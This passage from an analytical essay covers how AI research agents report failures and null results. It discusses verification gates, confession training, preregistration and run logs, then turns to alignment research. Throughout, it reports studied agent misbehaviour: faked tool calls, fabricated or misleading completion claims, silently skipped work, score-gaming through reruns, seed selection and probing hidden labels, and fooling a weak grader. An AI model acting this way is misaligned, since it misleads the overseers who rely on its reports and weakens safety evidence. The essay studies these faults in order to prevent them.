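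The agent without gates did not have to record its runs in MLflow, so it may have done the work even where a record is missing. The two failures in the second version were claims that the verification gate caught. They used computing time, but no false claim reached the report. Verification alone therefore seems to have stopped the unsupported claims, while the approval gate prevented wasted runs. The run took 26 minutes in total with both gates and 24 minutes without gates.

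Chen ran each task once, arguing that this is enough because the gate always gives the same verdict on the same run. But an agent's behavior varies from run to run. Even if the eight tasks were a random sample, no false claims in eight attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 37%.

The gates address fabrication and careless claims of completion, but they do little about selective reporting. They check one run at a time, so an agent could submit the best of ten runs and pass. They could also encourage selection. If the allowed range for a measure assumes the method works, a null result fails verification, and the system sends the plan back for revision. The agent could then change the plan or repeat the run until the result falls within the range. A safer range would exclude only impossible values, such as an accuracy above 100%.

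*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCIENTIST, a larger system that sets the required comparisons and files for each stage and has separate agents inspect the output. Failed checks, repairs and incomplete comparisons stay in the run record. The researchers compared XCIENTIST's claims with those of three other systems on three research tasks, checking whether the claims matched the cited literature, the code and the experiments.

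Wang and colleagues' counts add up to 3 mismatches in 362 checks on XCIENTIST's claims (0.8%), compared with 14 in 344 for the other systems (4%). Another 7% of XCIENTIST's checks could not be settled from the records, compared with 50% for the other systems. The main benefit is therefore that an outsider can check the work. However, Wang and colleagues audited their own system, and they did not measure whether its final reports mentioned more of the failures.

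Better records also help automated auditors. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers took 50 claims from each of three systems and inflated half of them. Auditing agents were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's structured records than with the other systems' records.

### Training models to admit failure

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to reward honesty separately from the quality of the answer. The model first answers as usual, then receives another message requesting a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that admits to cheating therefore gains reward for the confession without losing any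 for the answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

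In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak grader for both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was an easier way to earn the confession reward than inventing a convincing denial.

A research agent's confession could list every completed run that its paper leaves out. This would help with deliberate spin, because the agent has less to lose by admitting it. It would not help when the agent had failed to notice the problem, and OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion. The paper would also stay the same, so it would still mislead readers who didn't receive the confession. If editors rejected papers because of what agents confessed, and developers trained agents on those decisions, agents would again be penalized for admitting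 failures.

Developers can also reward models for admitting failure in the main answer. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI had reduced false claims by its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of the runs in which they left files unread. The reward may still have had some effect, since there was no GPT-5.6 model trained without it for comparison. A model could also learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it stopped early. The reward also gives the model a reason to call difficult tasks impossible, so training needs to include feasible tasks on which falsely claiming failure lowers the reward.

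Training that rewards only correct solutions can unpredictably change how often a model admits failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small model that already admitted many of its failures on arithmetic puzzles and trained it this way in 20 separate runs, changing only the random seed. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. A developer who tests one model for honest reporting therefore can't assume that a retrained copy will behave the same way.

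Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles made admissions much more consistent, though the small models solved fewer puzzles. Feng and colleagues also tried interrupting the model after a wrong answer. Telling it that the answer was wrong did not make admissions more consistent, but supplying the first words of an admission had a larger effect. This may help explain why required fields worked well for Zhu and colleagues, since a field labelled "limitation" also starts the admission for the model.

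Training could also reward correct null results directly. *Fisher-R1* (2026), a paper on training agents to test hypotheses, compares an agent's p-value and its decision on whether to reject the null hypothesis with a hidden answer key. Under this kind of scoring, an agent gets the same reward for correctly finding no effect as for correctly finding one. But someone has to know the right answer in advance, which is rarely possible in new research.

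### Accepting a study before its results exist

Human researchers have tested a stronger change of incentive in registered reports, which journals accept based only on the question and methods. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

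The format probably explains much of this difference, because it removes the main reason to hide a null result. But researchers chose the format themselves. Many of the registered reports were replications, and some researchers may have used the format for hypotheses they already doubted, so the 52-point gap does not isolate the effect of early acceptance.

A reviewer could accept an AI research agent's plan before the experiment and promise full credit for carrying it out, whatever the result. This would address deliberate spin, and naming the main outcome in advance would make it harder to present a failure as a success in the abstract. But an agent that misread its logs would still misreport them. The agent could also cheat by running the experiment first and submitting a plan that fits the result.

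### Registering plans and logging every run

A registry can make later changes to an agent's plan visible by storing the plan's hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Before the first run, the agent would write down its hypothesis, main measure and selection rule, and the registry would store the hash and the time.

Rocchia's study shows how preregistration can work. For each phase, Rocchia published the protocol, code and cases before the first measured run, and the program stopped if those files had changed. The paper reports that the main comparison in the second phase was not significant (p = 0.125) and that the LLM judge failed an accuracy check Rocchia had set in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that covers the exact model version, its settings and the full prompts.

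A timestamp on a registered plan does not show that the agent hadn't already run the experiment. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can query a released model, try several analyses and then register the one that worked. It proposes registering an analysis to be run on the next model released. For an AI research agent, the registry could instead release the test data or random seeds only after receiving the plan. Lucky results from the agent's earlier trials would then not carry over to the registered run.

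The plan should also list the expected runs. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) give the example of 24 planned jobs, of which 20 succeed. The record must account for all 24, and a retry counts as another attempt at the same job. In a small test, they put one fault into each of eight studies and had 18 language-model judges look for it. At least 16 judges flagged the fault when it was a visible contradiction, but only one did when it was a missing required result file.

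The judges did not have the plan, so they could not know that the file was required. A program with access to the plans caught all eight faults, but it also had the right rule for each one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a program judges better than a language model with the same information. A fixed list of runs could prevent sensible changes during a project. Waks and Glocker suggest setting rules in advance for making changes, and treating anything outside those rules as exploratory.

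An agent should not control the log of its own runs. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) presents a research assistant with a hash-chained lab notebook, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. An agent that controlled the whole notebook could still rebuild the chain undetected, unless someone else kept a copy of the latest hash. The chain also can't reveal a run that nobody entered. Every run has to go through the program that allocates computing time, so that program should write the log.

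Tampering is a real risk. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into agents that tried to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log that links each claim to its evidence. In its example, a draft claims a gain of 4.2 percentage points. The system stores the claim in a separate record that links to the experiment's log and the exact value the claim relies on. A checking program finds that the value does not match and marks the claim as unsupported. The agent can correct the claim, but the old version stays in the log, as do rejected candidates and failed replications. A reviewer can then look up what the agent discarded without reading every step.

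These links would mainly prevent careless errors and make selective reporting easier to detect. Yin and colleagues stress that a linked claim is not necessarily true. The 936-agent study kept a similar ledger of reported numbers, but it did not reveal runs missing from a paper. A rule that removed every unlinked number would also be too strict, since Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most numbers their checker could not certify were genuine. Even with a complete log, an agent can still call a negligible gain promising.

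### Credit for null results and failed refutations

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose markets in which people and AI agents trade scientific resources. Their proposal covers the economic value of negative results. They argue that new hypotheses are becoming almost free while physical experiments remain expensive. A reliable null result is then worth money to anyone about to run the same experiment.

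Giving agents a fixed reward for each null result would produce many trivial ones. Suppose a test has 80% power and a 10% false-positive rate, and an agent can use it on either a far-fetched idea with a 2% chance of working or an uncertain one with a 50% chance.

| Chance that the method works | Chance of a null result | Chance that the method works after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 0.5% |
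| 50% | 55% | 18% |

If agents are rewarded for each null result they report, far-fetched ideas earn the reward more often, although their null results tell readers almost nothing new. A better scheme would base the reward on how much a result, positive or null, changes the probability that the idea is correct. Someone other than the agent would have to set the starting probability before the run, because the agent could exaggerate it.

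An agent could also earn credit for a null result by implementing the method badly. To prevent this, the scheme could require a positive control, to show that the test can detect an effect, and a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any effect that matters.

A simpler change is to accept "no finding" as a result, which removes the pressure to turn a failed project into a paper. When Yang and colleagues lifted their ban on reporting failure, agents made up data about as often as before but disclosed doing so more often. The risk is that agents give up too soon, so a report of "no finding" should have to include the same account of completed runs as a positive paper.

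Fa and Culjak propose that a result should count as complete only once it includes the agent's best attempt to refute it. Journals would require analysis code that others can run, and reviewers would use agents to try to refute the main claim. As evidence that this is feasible, they cite POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis and limits the overall false-positive rate. POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time, but it can only analyse existing data.

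Requiring an agent to try to refute its own result addresses failures to notice problems, because the agent has to look for contrary evidence. But the agent could choose only tests that it expects the result to pass. A separate critic rewarded for refuting claims could instead search for an analysis that gives a null result, as one agent did in Fa and Culjak's vitamin D experiment. Registering the refutation attempts together with the main analysis would limit both problems.

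### A report form for a 40-run project

Several of these measures could be combined in one project. In a hypothetical example, an agent tests whether any of six penalty terms, A to F, makes a small classifier more accurate. Each run trains the classifier twice with the same seed, once with one of the penalties and once without it. The plan includes five runs for each penalty and reserves ten more to retest the best one.

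The plan also sets one percentage point as the smallest gain that matters. A test is positive if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero. It is null if the interval includes zero but not a one-point gain, and inconclusive if it includes both.

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Retest the penalty with the highest average gain over at least four completed runs, and lead the abstract with the retest | Agent, before the first run |
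| Runs planned | 40 | Agent, before the first run |
| Runs started | 37 (the first stage reached its time limit before three runs of F) | Scheduling program |
| Runs crashed | 5 (one of C, three of E and one in the retest) | Scheduling program |
| Runs completed | 32 | Scheduling program |
| Positive tests | 1, from 5 runs: A, +0.7 points (0.2 to 1.2) | Analysis program |
| Null tests | 4, from 23 runs: B, C, D and the retest of A, which gave +0.2 points (−0.1 to 0.5) | Analysis program |
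| Inconclusive tests | 2, from 4 runs: E and F | Analysis program |
| Outcome | No finding. A to D showed no gain that matters, and E and F remain open | Agent |

A program can check that the three runs that never started, the five crashes and the 32 completed runs add up to 40, and that the runs behind the positive, null and inconclusive tests add up to 32. If the agent left out an unfavourable run, the numbers would no longer match.

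Without the form, the agent could truthfully write that penalty A raised accuracy by 0.7 points over five seeds. Even if none of the penalties worked, at least one of six independent tests would come out positive about 14% of the time. The selection rule makes the agent lead with the retest result, which is not inflated by the luck that made A look best.

The agent fills in only the plan and the outcome, so it can't relabel a disappointing run as a crash. Crashes can still bias the results, because a penalty that makes training unstable may crash in the runs where it would have scored worst. Penalty E crashed in three of its five runs, so averaging the two that survived could make it look better than it is.

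The form can't show how many other projects the agent ran, so an agent could register ten and submit only the form from the most successful one. The registry would therefore have to publish every plan it received, including those for which no report arrived. The form could also ask for other details, such as when people intervened, drawn from the reporting checklist by Ding and colleagues, which matches each disclosure to the fault it is meant to reveal.

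Researchers could test the form with a task from the benchmark *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026). The agent is the first author of a paper and has the results of 12 experiments, but it is instructed to report only the twelfth and suppress the other 11. Researchers could give some agents the form and let others write freely, then count how many of those 11 results each group reports. Repeating the task without that instruction would show whether the form also helps when nobody asks the agent to hide results.

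## Why missing null results matter in automated alignment research

A complete count of runs matters most when the conclusion is that something did not happen. Alignment research, which studies whether AI systems reliably do what people intend, reaches many such conclusions. A null result is good news if researchers were testing a model for a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving its users, but bad news if they were testing a safeguard, because it means the safeguard made no measurable difference.

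An agent that favours good news would leave out null results about safeguards and positive results about dangers. Both omissions make a model look safer than it is. An agent looking for a striking warning would instead leave out the models that behaved well.

### No bad outcomes in 100 tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed instances. If an agent leaves out one of 100 accuracy scores, the average barely changes, but if it leaves out the only test in which a model committed sabotage, a finding like this becomes false.

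Suppose an agent reports 100 independent tests with no bad outcomes. The 95% upper bound on the true rate of bad outcomes is 3.0%, found by solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05. At that rate, 100 clean tests in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Now suppose the agent had run 130 tests and left out 30.

| What the 30 omitted tests contained | Bad outcomes in all 130 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
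|---|---|---|---|
| No bad outcomes | 0 | 0% | 2.3% |
| One bad outcome | 1 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Three bad outcomes | 3 | 2.3% | 5.9% |

If an agent runs 130 tests and reports only 100, all of them clean, the effect on the reported upper bound for the rate of bad outcomes depends on what it left out. If three of the 30 omitted tests had bad outcomes, the bound calculated from all 130 is nearly twice the reported one. If the omitted tests were all clean, the reported bound is slightly too cautious. The harm comes from omitting tests because of their outcomes, since dropping 30 at random would remove all three bad outcomes only about 1% of the time. An agent could easily remove all three without meaning to deceive, for example by blaming each strange answer on a fault in the test program and repeating the run until the answer looked normal.

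Rare dangers need far more tests. An agent needs about 3,000 tests with no bad outcome to put the upper bound on the rate of bad outcomes at one in 1,000. If it left out a single bad outcome, the correct bound would be more than 50% higher.

Researchers also have to decide whether refusals count as tests. Souly and colleagues observed that two of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused safety research tasks. A refusal is not sabotage, but it does not show what the model would have done had it accepted. If 40 of 100 tests ended in refusals, only 60 would count as evidence, and the upper bound would rise from 3.0% to 4.9%.

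### Why a mistake could go uncorrected

Other fields can often recover from a misleading result. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, compares alignment with research that makes AI more capable, where a developer can try again after a bad result spoils a training run. In alignment, there may be no second attempt if a bad result leads to a critical flaw in a safety case, which is the argument that a system is safe enough to use.

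A safeguard that doesn't work may show no fault until someone relies on it. If a monitor never raises an alarm, the model could be behaving well, or the monitor could be unable to detect sabotage. A null result from an earlier test of the monitor might be the only evidence that distinguishes the two.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none were trying to sabotage the work. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An omitted result is easy to miss, since a reviewer sees nothing wrong on the page.

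They also warn that the errors of many agents may be correlated, because the agents share weights, training data and methods. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and that each paper would find no scheming 30% of the time if the model is scheming and always if it isn't. If the errors are independent, ten papers that find no scheming reduce the chance of it to about one in 700,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a mistake that would make them find no scheming in any model, the chance that this one is scheming is still about 2.4%.

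Some evidence suggests that agents working separately make similar choices. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents worked on an alignment task and posted findings to a shared leaderboard. One task was to gather evidence that Claude's opinions were spreading among safety researchers. Two runs with different Claude models arrived at the same unusual evidence, the share of a testing program's changes that Claude had written. Agents in both runs also resubmitted nearly identical work to exploit a noisy score.

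This shows that agents may try the same things, but not that they leave out the same results. To test whether they do, researchers could give many copies of a model the same set of successes and failures to write up, then count how often the copies omitted the same failures. They could compare the results with those for agents from several developers.

The speed of the work makes omissions harder to find. Arcadia's runs typically lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. The agents' descriptions also became harder to understand as a run went on. In one run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused, but when Arcadia later questioned copies of the agents about their goals, it found that one had made more than ten near-duplicate submissions to benefit from noise.

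### How laboratories' agents treated failures

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on supervising a strong model with a weaker one. The weak model labels the training data, often wrongly, and the agents look for ways to train the strong model well despite the errors. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

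Some agents used luck to raise their scores. In an extreme case, an agent trained models under many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues disclosed these tactics and tried two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of data. The best idea worked on mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics.

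They also reported their own failed attempt to apply one of the leading ideas to a larger model in Anthropic's production system, where it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They had tried only one simple way of asking for the larger model's own judgments, and suspected that it had not drawn them out well enough. The result is therefore inconclusive about the idea, but other researchers can learn from it which version of the experiment not to repeat.

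A later Anthropic project made failures easier to see. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small models to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Before each experiment, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, which the system froze so that the agent could not change it to fit the result. Every result then went to a shared forum and leaderboard. The published charts include the weaker methods and those rejected for damaging other abilities, so readers can see that the winning method against deception was one of 163.

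Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the highest of about 150 noisy scores is too high on average, so they used a separate benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further. They then tested that method with Petri, an automated audit that had played no part in the choice. A monitor that read the agents' transcripts found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), and 26 of the 39 involved rerunning an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. The 2.4% is a minimum because the monitor can miss cheating, and the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

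The study's claim that its best methods do not damage general abilities is weaker than it looks, because the system rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score on an ability test fell entirely below the original model's score. Suppose such a test had 200 questions and the original model got 60% right. A trained model that got 54% right would pass, because its interval would extend to about 61%. A longer test could detect a smaller loss, but only in the abilities it measures. Anthropic lists possible damage to unmeasured abilities among the study's limitations, along with failures so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them.

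Less formal accounts describe agents that hide failures. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher recalls asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published study and try some variations. The model often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it, though it typically admitted this immediately when asked. The skipped parts tended to be the harder ones, which in a safety test could be the cases where a safeguard is most likely to fail.

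Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes similar optimism in agents that study how models work internally. Some reported weak results as "meaningful signal" or highlighted the one input in 100 that gave a positive result. These are impressions from daily use rather than a measured rate, and most involve models that have since been replaced. Outside alignment, Fei and colleagues used an AI judge, which found that agents had reported success while burying negative results in 78% of the analyses it examined.

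### Reasons not to treat alignment as special

Medicine has the same problem. Patients can die if companies hide failed drug trials, and the risk that remains after 100 clean tests is calculated the same way whether the bad outcome is sabotage or a heart attack. This similarity supports copying medicine's rules, such as registering trials in advance, but gives little reason to hold alignment research to a stricter standard than medicine.

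The argument for giving missing null results extra weight in alignment research depends on whether anyone can correct the resulting mistake in time. If a method for reducing sycophancy stops working after release, users will probably notice and the developer can replace it. A missing null result matters much more if its absence leads people to give a system powers that they could not easily take back.

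Developers can sometimes get a second chance by releasing a model gradually. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model designed for long tasks, which failed in ways the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. This weakens the claim that alignment researchers get only one attempt. But complete reporting of the earlier tests would not have revealed the problem, because those tests did not cover it.

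Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about experimental alignment research. It resembles ordinary science, and many of its experiments are quick and need relatively little computing power. Someone who doubts a result can often repeat the test and find a null result that the first agent left out. Carlsmith worries more about work that no experiment can check in time, which includes parts of building a safety case. A missing null result can do lasting damage there, because the people combining the results may not know they need to repeat anything.

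Goodfire points out that unreviewed experiments, unlike tangled, unreviewed code, do not stop people from continuing related work. This is true of exploratory results, whose review can wait until someone needs them. It is less reassuring if another agent has already cited the unreviewed results as evidence that a model is safe.

Many null results also deserve little attention. If agents wrote a full paper about each of 1,601 methods and a person spent two hours checking each paper, checking them all would take more than a year and a half of full-time work. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers who face so much material will miss more mistakes. Most failed attempts need only a line in a table, which preserves the count of attempts.

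A false null result can also do harm by leading agents to reject a good safeguard. Suppose a safeguard halves the rate of bad behaviour from 10% to 5%, and an agent compares 100 tests with it and 100 without. The difference would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. If other agents treated each non-significant result as a failure, they would reject this safeguard about three times out of four.

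Faulty experiments can have the same effect. Wen and colleagues describe how a method can score badly because its training became unstable. A search program that looks only at scores may drop that line of research, while an agent that reads the training logs could correct a setting and try again. People make this mistake too. A researcher at Arcadia dismissed a run as worthless, but questioning the agents afterwards revealed periods of useful work.

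### What makes a null result worth reporting

Every completed test should be counted, but a null result supports a conclusion only if the test could have found the effect. That first requires enough statistical power. In the example of the safeguard that halves bad behaviour, an agent would need about 435 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Chen and colleagues report two null results that differ in power. They found similar performance in 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 that did not. They also found no detectable loss when they removed internet access, but they had only one run per condition and called the evidence suggestive. The first result is much more informative, although its value depends on how large a difference 30 runs per group could have missed.

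The second requirement is a positive control. When testing a safeguard, researchers could use another safeguard that already works under the same conditions. In the production experiment by Wen and colleagues, a method known to improve that model would have helped show whether the set-up was at fault. When testing for a dangerous tendency, researchers can train a model to have it and check that the test detects it.

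A positive control also lets researchers correct the upper bound. If a test detects only half of all bad outcomes, 100 clean results are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, rather than 3%. Even this correction may be too small, because planted misbehaviour may be easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises on its own.

The third requirement is to state the scope, including the model version, the kinds and lengths of tasks, and how refusals were handled. The title of Chen and colleagues' report makes a general claim about alignment failures. Another version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better because the agents worked only on problems researchers already knew how to measure.

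An agent could meet all three requirements in a few lines. It might report no sabotage in 60 completed coding tasks of up to an hour, 40 refusals, and a test that caught eight of ten planted cases. From this, a reader could calculate an upper bound of about 6% on the rate of sabotage in tasks of that kind. If the test's detection rate were only 44%, the lowest rate compatible with those ten cases, the bound would be about 11%. Neither bound would apply to a task that lasts a week.
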